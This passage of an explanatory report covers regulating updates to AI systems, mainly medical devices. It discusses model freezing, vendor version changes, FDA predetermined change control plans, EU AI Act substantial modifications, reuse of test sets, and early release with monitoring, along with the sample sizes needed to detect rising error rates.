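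The FDA has since authorised many more AI devices, and it now lets some makers get listed changes approved in advance, which the next section covers. In October 2023, however, the agency said it had not authorised any device that used generative AI or ran on a large language model. Makers introduced foundation models for narrower tasks. In early 2025, for example, the FDA cleared a tool from Aidoc that uses a foundation model for medical images to flag CT scans with possible rib fractures. In August 2026 the agency was still asking the public what evidence it should require for generative devices.

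Language models also fit the 2019 definition badly, even when nobody changes them. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent an open model the same request 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server was processing each request alongside a varying number of others, which changed the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When they rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. A regulator who insists on the same result each time would have to certify the server software too. A more practical rule would require the system's parts to stay fixed and certify how often its answers are wrong.

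### Freezing a rented model

A company that owns its model can store the file and keep using it, but one that rents a model depends on the provider's dated versions and how long the provider keeps them running. OpenAI advises customers who need consistent behaviour to request a dated version, which is known as *pinning*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic retire old versions. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice in its published policy, and Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models, has promised to keep generally available versions running for at least a year.

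Sixty days' notice is very short for a certified product. The FDA's target for deciding on an ordinary device clearance is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. Even a vendor that applied on the day it received notice could lose the old model before the FDA ruled on the new one, and it would have to test the replacement before applying. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That prevents their permanent loss but does not entitle customers to keep running them.

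Pinning a model version normally fixes only the weights, so the provider can still change other parts of the system. In November 2023, OpenAI began attaching a code to its answers so that developers could notice when the configuration behind a model had changed, which can happen even when the version name stays the same.

Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of such a case in September 2025. Three faults in its infrastructure had made some of its models' answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A product pinned to Claude Sonnet 4 would have kept the same model name throughout.

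A vendor can watch for this by sending the same test questions every day, but small faults are easy to miss. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and the vendor sends 100 questions a day, there is a 45% chance that it affects none of that day's questions. Contracts can require notice of changes to filters and server software, and can set a retirement date later than the certificate's expiry. The most complete solution is to download an open model and run it on the vendor's own servers. The vendor can then freeze everything, but it must also keep the system secure itself, and the best open models are some months behind the leading ones.

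### What freezing costs

The most obvious drawback of freezing a system is that known faults stay in place. Suppose engineers find a way to halve an X-ray model's miss rate, from 1 in 100 tumours to 1 in 200, and the review takes six months. If hospitals use the model on 10,000 tumours in that time, waiting means 50 more missed tumours. But if the repair went wrong, doubled the original miss rate and went unnoticed until the review ended, installing it immediately would cause 100 extra misses. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of a bad repair is above one in three.

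Few engineers would release a repair that risky, so freezing looks too strict in this example. Freezing is easier to justify when a bad repair could do far more harm than a good one prevents, as in an aircraft's flight controls. A faster review also reduces the harm done while a repair waits for approval, and a regulator can limit that harm without changing any code. If the model misses tumours mainly behind the heart, the regulator can tell hospitals not to rely on it for that area.

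Security fixes are more urgent because attackers may exploit a weakness as soon as they learn of it. The FDA's 2017 guidance generally let makers install a change without a new application if its only effect on the device was to strengthen security. A patch to a hospital computer's operating system might qualify. A defence against hidden text that tricks a language model into following an attacker's orders probably would not, because it also changes how the model treats legitimate instructions. Security can also be a reason for more review. EASA's *AMC/GM to Part 21* (2020) expanded its guidance on major changes to include some that could give outsiders unauthorised access to an aircraft's systems.

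A frozen model also learns nothing from its users. A radiologist may correct the same mistake every week for a year. The vendor can save the corrections for the next version, but the radiologist has to keep making them until then.

Learning directly from use can mislead a model, however, because its warnings change the outcomes it learns from. Suppose 1,000 patients have a warning sign, and 200 of them would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags all 1,000, nurses watch them closely, and only 50 deteriorate. Among 1,000 patients without the sign, 100 deteriorate. A new model trained on these records would associate the sign with a lower risk, 5% instead of 10%. If the hospital switched to the new model, patients with the sign would lose their extra care, and about 200 in every 1,000 would deteriorate. Freezing the original model avoids this problem. The hospital could also avoid it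 by withholding the model's warnings for a small random group and learning from their results, but those patients would lose the benefit of the model.

### How a frozen model loses accuracy

Freezing also does not prevent drift. Bret Nestor and colleagues measured it in 2019 with records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, as if the hospital had frozen them. After the hospital switched to a new record-keeping system in 2008, the score of one type of model that predicted deaths fell by 0.29, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the model always rates patients who die as higher-risk than those who survive.

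The new system stored many measurements under new labels, so the models no longer received information they relied on, even though the patients had not suddenly changed. When the researchers grouped the labels by medical meaning, so that heart rate was treated as the same measurement in both systems, the loss shrank to 0.06. Better design before the freeze could therefore have prevented much of the damage. A hospital that freezes a model also needs to control changes to the systems that supply its data.

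Better medicine can make a frozen model wrong too. EuroSCORE, a formula that European researchers based on operations in 1995, estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. In 2010, Samer Nashef and colleagues checked it on 22,381 patients in 43 countries. The standard version predicted that 7.6% would die, but only 3.9% did, because surgery had become safer while the formula stayed the same. A hospital where 6% of typical patients died would have looked better than expected, although its death rate was about 50% above the average. The researchers produced a new formula from the 2010 data.

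Some of this change is a sign that a model works. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument by van Amsterdam and colleagues that an effective model should change the world it makes predictions about. If a warning system saves patients, fewer of the patients it flags will die. Its predicted death rates will then look too high, and someone who judges the system only by its accuracy might switch it off even though it is saving lives.

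### The "regulatory lockdown" argument

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argue that the choice between locked and adaptive systems misses the main risks of medical AI. They wrote in response to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed ways to let algorithms change after approval. The risks they have in mind are these:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, as they did when the Boston hospital replaced its record system.
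- *Concept drift*: the link between inputs and outcomes changes, as it did when heart surgery became safer.
- *Instability*: a small difference in the data produces a large difference in the answer, so that two nearly identical patients may get opposite advice.

Freezing prevents none of these problems. A locked but unstable model will give the same two patients opposite advice every time. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators and companies to work together to monitor systems continuously where people use them. Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* reports that they want regulators to prioritize this monitoring over planning for future changes to algorithms.

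Supporters of freezing can accept the whole list and still want the model to stay the same. An update adds a fourth source of error to the other three, because it can introduce regressions. Babic and colleagues themselves warn in Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* that subtle changes to a model's parameters, as well as new types of data, "can cause large and costly mistakes". Freezing at least rules out changes to the model as a cause, so if its results get worse, the cause must lie in the patients, the equipment or the way people use it.

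Frequent updates can also leave too little time for monitoring to detect a fault. Suppose an X-ray model's miss rate doubles from 1 in 100 tumours to 2 in 100. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 900 tumours with known diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the hospitals using the model see 100 tumours a month, that takes nine months. A vendor that releases a new version every month would have replaced the faulty one long before anyone could tell it was worse, and the next version might have the same fault. Pooling the results of all nine versions would reveal a fault they shared, but could hide a fault in only one of them.

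Babic and colleagues have the stronger argument if freezing means that nobody checks the system after approval, but aviation shows that a frozen system can still be monitored. EASA wants companies to set performance thresholds before approval, record data in service and check whether a frozen model is still receiving the kinds of input it was certified for. Regulators must also decide what should happen when a monitor raises an alarm. Under a strict freeze, the operator stops using the model or restricts it to the cases where it still works, and waits for a new certificate. This is tolerable where an older method can take over, such as a radiologist reading scans without assistance. It works badly where conditions change faster than reviewers can approve new versions. Spammers rewrite their messages as soon as they learn what gets through, so a frozen spam filter might be of little use by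 the time a certifier approved its replacement.

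## The case for approving future changes in advance

A regulator can review changes before anyone makes them, which avoids most of the delay a strict freeze causes. It certifies the present system and approves a limited set of later changes, along with the tests each must pass. The X-ray vendor, for example, might get permission to retrain its model every year if each new version finds all the tumours in 299 X-rays that its developers have never seen. A version that passes can go into use the same day.

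Supporters of this approach accept that a new version needs its own test, but they see no need for the company to wait while officials read the results. A reviewer can judge in advance whether the test is good enough, and the company can then run it and act on the result. The drawback is that nobody outside the company checks the result before patients depend on the new version.

### The FDA's change control plans

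The FDA calls this arrangement a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). It proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans a clear legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a 2024 version with the same title. A summary by two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), shows that the new version kept the three parts of a plan:

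- *Description of modifications*: The maker lists a small number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- *Modification protocol*: For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark beforehand.
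- *Impact assessment*: The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The last part matters because changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose one update makes a heart monitor more sensitive in older patients, and another lets it use a new sensor that reads slightly high. Together they could set off constant false alarms on a ward full of older patients.

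The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Comparing it with the original prevents the gradual decline described in the previous section, in which a device lost one point of accuracy with each of ten updates. Similarly, a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the original maker later changed under a plan.

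The agency will consider plans in which software retrains a model and installs the new version without human involvement, though it suggests firm limits on such updates. Companies are more cautious in practice. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, notes that devices on the market are generally still locked and that even changes within an approved plan need controlled testing.

### What a plan cannot cover

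Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and usually within the conditions and patient groups for which the FDA authorised it. The agency illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
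| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining on more patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, if the maker judges the results by a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

As the ventilator example shows, a maker has to follow the agreed method even when the change is on the list. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too. Small changes that never needed an application don't need a plan either. Plans are therefore useful for changes important enough for the FDA to review but predictable enough to describe in advance.

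If an update fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the update out. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, as might happen if someone loaded a damaged data file. A maker that ignores its plan is generally selling what American law calls an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

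### One example from start to finish

The FDA's first example is software for intensive care. It reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the new version must reduce them significantly, and its *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, may not fall more than a set amount below the original's.

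The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the limit is three percentage points. The maker has to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version detects more than 87%. The maker collects new recordings, retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 emergencies kept out of training. The new version detects 895, or 89.5%. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate is probably at least 87.9%, so it passes this part. On the same recordings, false alarms fall from 400 to 300, which is very unlikely to be luck. The maker updates the device's labelling, tells users what has changed, records the tests and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

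Whether the update passes depends heavily on the number of emergencies in the test. If the maker had tested only 200 and the new version had detected 179, its score would still be 89.5%, but the lower bound would be about 85.9% and the update would fail. A version that only just met the limit could miss up to 30 more emergencies in every 1,000 than the original. By approving the plan, the FDA would accept in advance that fewer false alarms could justify the additional misses, perhaps because staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

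The agency then supposes that the maker retrains the model again. The model's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, but it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. This ability could be far more valuable than the planned improvement, but the maker still needs a new application to advertise it because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

### How widely makers use the plans

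Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them for 30 of 295 clearances, about 10%. Together these two counts include 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek's team found in three, so the researchers must have identified plans differently. In every count, most devices had no plan. That was still true in the second quarter of 2026, when only 12 of 86 had one, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

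Dabek and colleagues call the low use a missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. One likely reason for the low use is that a company changing its own cleared device can sometimes file a shorter application, called a Special 510(k). Innolitics found that the median time to a decision that quarter was 29 days for these applications and 170.5 days for ordinary ones. Makers used the shorter application to change a mammography model and its outputs, and to extend a brain-scan tool to adolescents. A company that updates its product once a year may prefer waiting a month to writing a detailed plan for changes it might never make.

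A tenth of the plans in Dabek's study did not publicly list their modifications, so outsiders cannot fully know which kinds of change the plans cover. Retraining is one documented use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original (specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The maker also had to show that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

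An approved update can still confuse the people who use the device. For example, a radiologist may trust a new model on images that only the old one handled well. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term *update opacity* for users' inability to tell why the same input now produces a different output. Because reporting every change would overwhelm users, they propose reporting only those large enough to affect how far users should rely on the system. Among the plans in Dabek's study that explained how users would be notified, 70% used labelling or instructions and only 33% used messages in the software itself, though hospital staff are much more likely to see a message on the screen than a revised manual.

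### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act also lets companies plan changes in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets the law's requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

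Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it described quarterly retraining in its first assessment and follows that description, the retraining is not a substantial modification. If it makes an unplanned switch to a new model and the software becomes much less accurate for older applicants, the switch probably is a substantial modification. Selling the same software to choose employees for redundancy would change its purpose. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, as long as the company specified those changes at the first assessment and recorded them in its technical documents.

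*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the description must be. A company therefore cannot be sure whether promising to "retrain regularly" is enough or whether it needs something closer to an FDA plan. The paper adds that EU medical-device law has no directly equivalent concept, so the maker of a medical AI system may have to answer two different legal questions about the same update.

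The two systems also differ in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews every PCCP. In the EU, medical devices usually need assessment by an outside body, but for most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore write the list of permitted changes, approve the list and later decide whether an update is on it, without an outside reviewer.

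Nobody knows how well the exemption works, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. Amendments in 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In general, the duties won't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged even when an update would make them safer.

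### The problem of reused tests

Approval in advance makes frequent updates practical, so a company can get a poor version through by luck, like the vendor who submits twenty models in turn. If each of twenty useless updates has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. This assumes that the results are independent, which is reasonable if every test uses new cases. If twenty similar versions are all tested on the same cases, they tend to pass or fail together. The chance that any of them passes is then lower, but several may pass at once, and in the long run an average of one useless update in twenty still passes. The FDA's rule on repeating failed tests can add to the problem, because a maker that finds an excuse to repeat one raises a useless update's chance of passing from 5% to almost 10%.

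Reusing test cases creates another danger, because developers can learn about the test from their scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme form of this in 2015. In one version, someone who knows nothing about medicine takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, half of them "yes". This person submits 100 sets of random answers, sees the score for each, and reverses all the answers in any set that scores below half. Combining the 100 sets by majority vote then gives answers that score about 60% on that test but only 50% on new patients. No honest developer would do this, but a team that keeps whichever adjustments raise its test score does something similar on a smaller scale.

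Ordinary reuse may be less harmful than this suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models that did best on the old test generally still did best. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably somewhat harder, and found little sign that developers had adapted their models to the old test. But the old test had 50,000 images, and a medical test with a few hundred cases is much easier to fit by accident.

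The simplest remedy is to use fresh test cases for every update. This prevents developers from learning the test and keeps the cases current as patients and equipment change. Lucky passes can still accumulate, so the company also has to divide the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass among its updates, as in TÜV Austria's scheme. With twenty updates, each gets 0.25%. By the failure-free formula, showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 then takes 597 tumour images per update, or 11,940 in all.

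A cheaper remedy is to have an independent body keep the test secret and tell the company only whether each version passed. After one result, the company's next version can depend only on whether the last one passed or failed, apart from what it learns elsewhere. After two results, there are four possible histories, and so on. Over twenty rounds, the company could therefore produce at most 2²⁰ − 1 different versions, or about a million. Dividing the 5% by this number protects against every one of them:

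n = ln(0.05 / 1,048,575) / ln(0.99) ≈ 1,678.

So a single secret set of 1,678 tumour images would be enough for all twenty updates, about a seventh of the number that fresh tests would require. But good updates would fail more often. A version that misses only one tumour in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 299 images without a miss, but only a 19% chance with 1,678. In 2022, Jean Feng and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, published better ways to divide the 5% so that more good updates pass. The agency asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it, but does not prescribe a method in its guidance.

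### When the vendor changes the model

A device maker can promise to test every change it makes, but that promise is much harder to keep when its product runs on another company's foundation model. The vendor may update the model for millions of customers without considering one hospital product. The maker may not learn of the update in time to test it, and unless it has pinned a version, it cannot keep the old model if the new one fails.

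In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to vendors' updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls as possibilities, according to Covington. A contract could require 90 days' notice of a change, while a technical control could block any model version that the maker has not tested. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible responses to a change, from only documenting it in the maker's own quality records to getting the FDA's authorisation before putting it into use.

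The agency also suggests repeating the benchmarks from a device's original competency assessment and comparing the results. This would give the maker a baseline for judging a new model, even if the vendor did not explain what had changed. But MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA has no record of such updates.

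Another proposal, the FDA's idea of a *foundation model device master file*, would let a vendor give the agency confidential details of its model that it withholds from customers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known weaknesses, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. With the vendor's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. The vendor could then describe the model once, even if 100 products used it.

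The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own product was safe. The vendor would also send the details to the FDA without having to show them to the maker. If the file showed that a model often confuses micrograms with milligrams, an FDA reviewer would know to ask about doses, but the company designing the tests might not know to check them. Vendors may also see little reason to take part if medical products bring in only a small share of their income.

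The more basic objection is that nobody can list the changes to a general-purpose model in advance. According to the Hall Render summary, the FDA itself recognises that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully. In the intensive-care example, reviewers know roughly what retraining is meant to do, so they can agree on the right tests. But a vendor's new general-purpose model may be better at diagnosis, worse at arithmetic, more willing to guess and easier for patients to manipulate. Even the small intensive-care model gained an ability that its maker had not planned.

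One option is to approve the tests without trying to predict every change. A plan could let the maker switch to any new version of a named model if the finished product passes the full set of tests again. This could work well for a narrow product. If software uses a language model only to copy drug doses from doctors' letters into a table, the maker can sample real letters, check the doses and treat the model as a replaceable part. Unexpected changes in the model's knowledge of history would not matter.

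Advance approval works less well for a chatbot that answers any medical question. Reviewers based the original tests partly on how earlier models failed, and a new model may fail in ways those tests don't cover. The maker would also have to repeat much of the clinical work, since a change in how the chatbot questions patients can change what they tell it. Advance approval would therefore save the months of waiting for the FDA's decision but little of the cost of gathering evidence.

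## The case for early release with monitoring

A company with an approved plan for changes still has to gather most of its evidence before anyone uses a new version. Supporters of early release would gather more of it afterwards. They argue that a test before release covers one version at one moment, and that both the system and its users soon change. They would therefore allow a system to be released on less evidence, restrict what it may do and how many people it reaches, monitor its results, and withdraw permission if performance falls.

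Software companies already release many ordinary updates this way. They send a new version to perhaps 1% of users, compare its error rate with the old version's, and then either extend it to everyone or reverse it within minutes. This suits a spam filter better than a system that reads X-rays, because users soon notice when real mail disappears and a few hours of errors do little lasting harm, whereas a missed tumour may stay hidden for a year.

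### The FDA's proposed trade

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from a law firm, explains the reasoning. Testing before release probably cannot capture everything a device will do if its answers vary and its underlying model keeps changing. The FDA suggests three monitoring tools:

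- *Repeated benchmarks*: The company periodically reruns its original tests against the same pass marks. A nightly run could reveal that a vendor has changed the model, but not that the hospital's patients have changed.
- *Clinician review of samples*: Independent clinicians read a sample of real requests and answers. This can uncover errors that no benchmark anticipated, but clinicians' time is expensive.
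- *Drift detection*: Software watches for signs of worsening performance after a change in the patients, the data or parts of the model. Unlike clinicians, it can check every case.

The agency also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this work, which would make it affordable to check far more answers.

Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours early release with monitoring. It argues that a large study can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring can be paid for out of sales. Monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. In 2024 the firm proposed to the FDA that a language model write test cases resembling each hospital's patients, so that software could check the device against them every night. These checks would quickly expose a change by the vendor, but the invented cases may leave out whatever is unusual about the hospital's real patients.

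Innolitics, whose clients would benefit from the trade, argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. This weakens the firm's case because, if that is true, the FDA would give up evidence before release in exchange for monitoring that would happen without the trade. The agency would gain only if the trade also gave it access to the results and the power to act on them.

### Doubts about who would do the monitoring

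Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has made a similar offer before. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks lets the agency authorise a device while questions about effectiveness remain, if later data could answer them. In Lenz's experience as a device-regulation specialist, the agency has been reluctant to do this. She adds that the monitoring may require new legal powers, because current quality rules call for new checks when a maker changes a design, but a generative device can get worse without a design change.

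The FDA's experience with drugs gives it some reason to be reluctant to grant early approval, which can be slow to reverse. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and required a further trial. Results reported in 2019 showed that the drug did not work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. The manufacturer had contested the withdrawal, and many doctors had come to rely on the drug.

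According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the agency may rely heavily on companies to report on themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said in her experience "that's not always happening".

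Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health-care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies, rather than providers, responsible for safety and performance, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The makers are best equipped to run benchmarks, but they cannot monitor results without the hospital's records, because only the hospital can see what happened to the patient.

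The AMA responded to the paper in October by calling for "risk-based oversight" that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. That principle alone does not settle the FDA's question. A regulator could apply it by accepting less early evidence for a device that explains test results but not for one that adjusts insulin. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

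Many hospitals may also lack the staff and systems for this monitoring. FDA officials argued in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that repeated local monitoring should be central to managing medical AI. But Robert Califf, then head of the agency, said in 2024 that he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

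### Devices that reach patients before authorisation

The FDA has already begun a small experiment with early release, called TEMPO. Manufacturers in the pilot can offer devices to patients in a Medicare programme for chronic disease without first obtaining authorisation. The FDA allows this through *enforcement discretion*, choosing not to enforce rules that still exist. In return, companies collect and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot, so taking part is not a form of certification.

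The glucose-monitor company Dexcom became the first participant in July 2026. The pilot later grew to four companies, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of them use generative AI. Cadence Solutions' software helps clinicians adjust blood-pressure drugs, and Limbic offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. These products are entering use before the FDA has authorised any generative device. Innolitics cites UpDoc's software, which the agency cleared in December 2025, as a partial exception. It uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for decisions.

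McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* explains that companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules for experimental devices, including informed-consent obligations, and must later apply for authorisation. Waiving consent makes the pilot cheaper to run but may leave patients unaware that they are helping to test the product. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the permission is temporary and that the FDA can narrow or withdraw it if safety problems arise or a company misses its milestones. However, the agency has not fixed in advance how long the permission lasts or what evidence a company must produce, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has let a weak product continue for too long.

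Real-world data can also make a product look better than it is. Many people join a blood-pressure programme after an unusually high reading, and their next reading tends to be lower even if nobody treats them. A company that compares each patient's first reading with a later one will count some of this fall as a benefit of its software. To find out how much the software helped, the company needs to compare its users with similar patients who do not use it.

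### Learner plates for medical AI

Britain may adopt a more formal version of early release. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the country's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, recommended staged authorisation for new AI models. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would get fuller authorisation once it had been shown to be safe in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers must display. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a public database of safety information and stronger enforcement powers. The government has not yet responded.

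HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a scheme in which companies would form partnerships with hospitals that can show they are ready to use AI safely, and would gather evidence there for full authorisation. Contracts would state which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital does, so that front-line staff are not left with all the responsibility. Manufacturers that break the rules could face fines. Monitoring can't protect patients from products that avoid it by being classified as lower risk than they are, and the commission found that many companies put their own AI products in the lowest risk class, which lets them register a product without outside review.

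Starting in well-prepared hospitals protects the first patients, but it makes the evidence less representative, because staff trained to question an AI system will catch errors that tired staff elsewhere would miss. The regulator could reduce this problem by adding a few ordinary hospitals before granting full authorisation. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the "real test" would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

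### Permission that lapses

Withdrawing a product usually requires an official to decide that it has become unsafe, often against the wishes of its maker and users. Some proposals would instead end permission unless current evidence supports it. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes an expiring digital certificate that hospitals and insurers could check automatically. A regulator could cancel it early after a serious incident or a fall in performance. An AI system would need an adequate score on each of five measures, including human control and the quality of its records. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to pass. A company that collected too little evidence would have a wide margin and could lose its permission for that reason alone.

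Saparning's scoring needs work, however, because it defines the risk score as expected harm but approves a system only if the score is above a minimum. Taken literally, this rule would make more dangerous systems easier to approve.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a permission scheme for robots, which their company, Wybe Labs, is developing. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. To move from provisional to full permission in a hospital or care home, a robot might need 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. If its results later fell below the required level, the scheme would automatically suspend its permission and lower its level of autonomy. Robots that learn on site would have a lower maximum level of autonomy than those that do not. Experience in an institution would not count towards permission to work in private homes.

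Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds, and 400 hours is a short test. The limit allows one intervention in that time. A robot that needed one could have a true rate of up to about 1.2 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence, almost five times the limit. A robot whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have a 26% chance of failing.

The X-ray clinic would face the same difficulty if permission to use a model expired every three months. A strict rule might renew it only if the model found the tumour in every one of 299 new X-rays. A model that misses one tumour in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing this test once, but only a 30% chance of passing all four tests in a year. The clinic could instead suspend a model only when the results show, with 95% confidence, that it misses more than 1 in 100. A model that misses 2 in 100 would then have about a 60% chance of passing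 each test. The choice between the rules depends on whether losing a good model is worse than keeping a bad one, which depends on how well the clinic can manage without a model.

### How many errors occur before an alarm

Monitoring limits harm only if it detects a problem soon enough. Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the worse rate that the monitor should detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change, a standard approximation gives the number of cases that someone must review:

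n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

If errors double from 1% to 2%, this comes to about 800 cases. (The section on freezing gives 900 because its exact calculation accounts for errors coming in whole numbers, which requires slightly more cases.) In 800 cases, a reviewer would expect about 8 errors at the normal rate and 16 at the higher one. With far fewer cases, chance could easily hide the difference. The 250 renewals per class of drug that doctors review in Utah's pilot would usually be too few to detect the doubling.

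If reviewers check only 2% of outputs, users receive 40,000 outputs by the time reviewers have checked 800. Those 40,000 contain about 400 more errors than they would at the normal error rate. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

| Change in error rate | Cases to review | Outputs released, if reviewers see 2% | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 2,800 | 140,000 | 700 |
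| 1% to 2% | 800 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 1% to 3% | 240 | 12,000 | 240 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 400,000 | 400 |

A slight decline can therefore do more total harm before anyone notices it than a severe one. The last row also shows that a doubling of the error rate causes no fewer extra errors in a more reliable system, because reviewers need proportionally more cases to detect the change.

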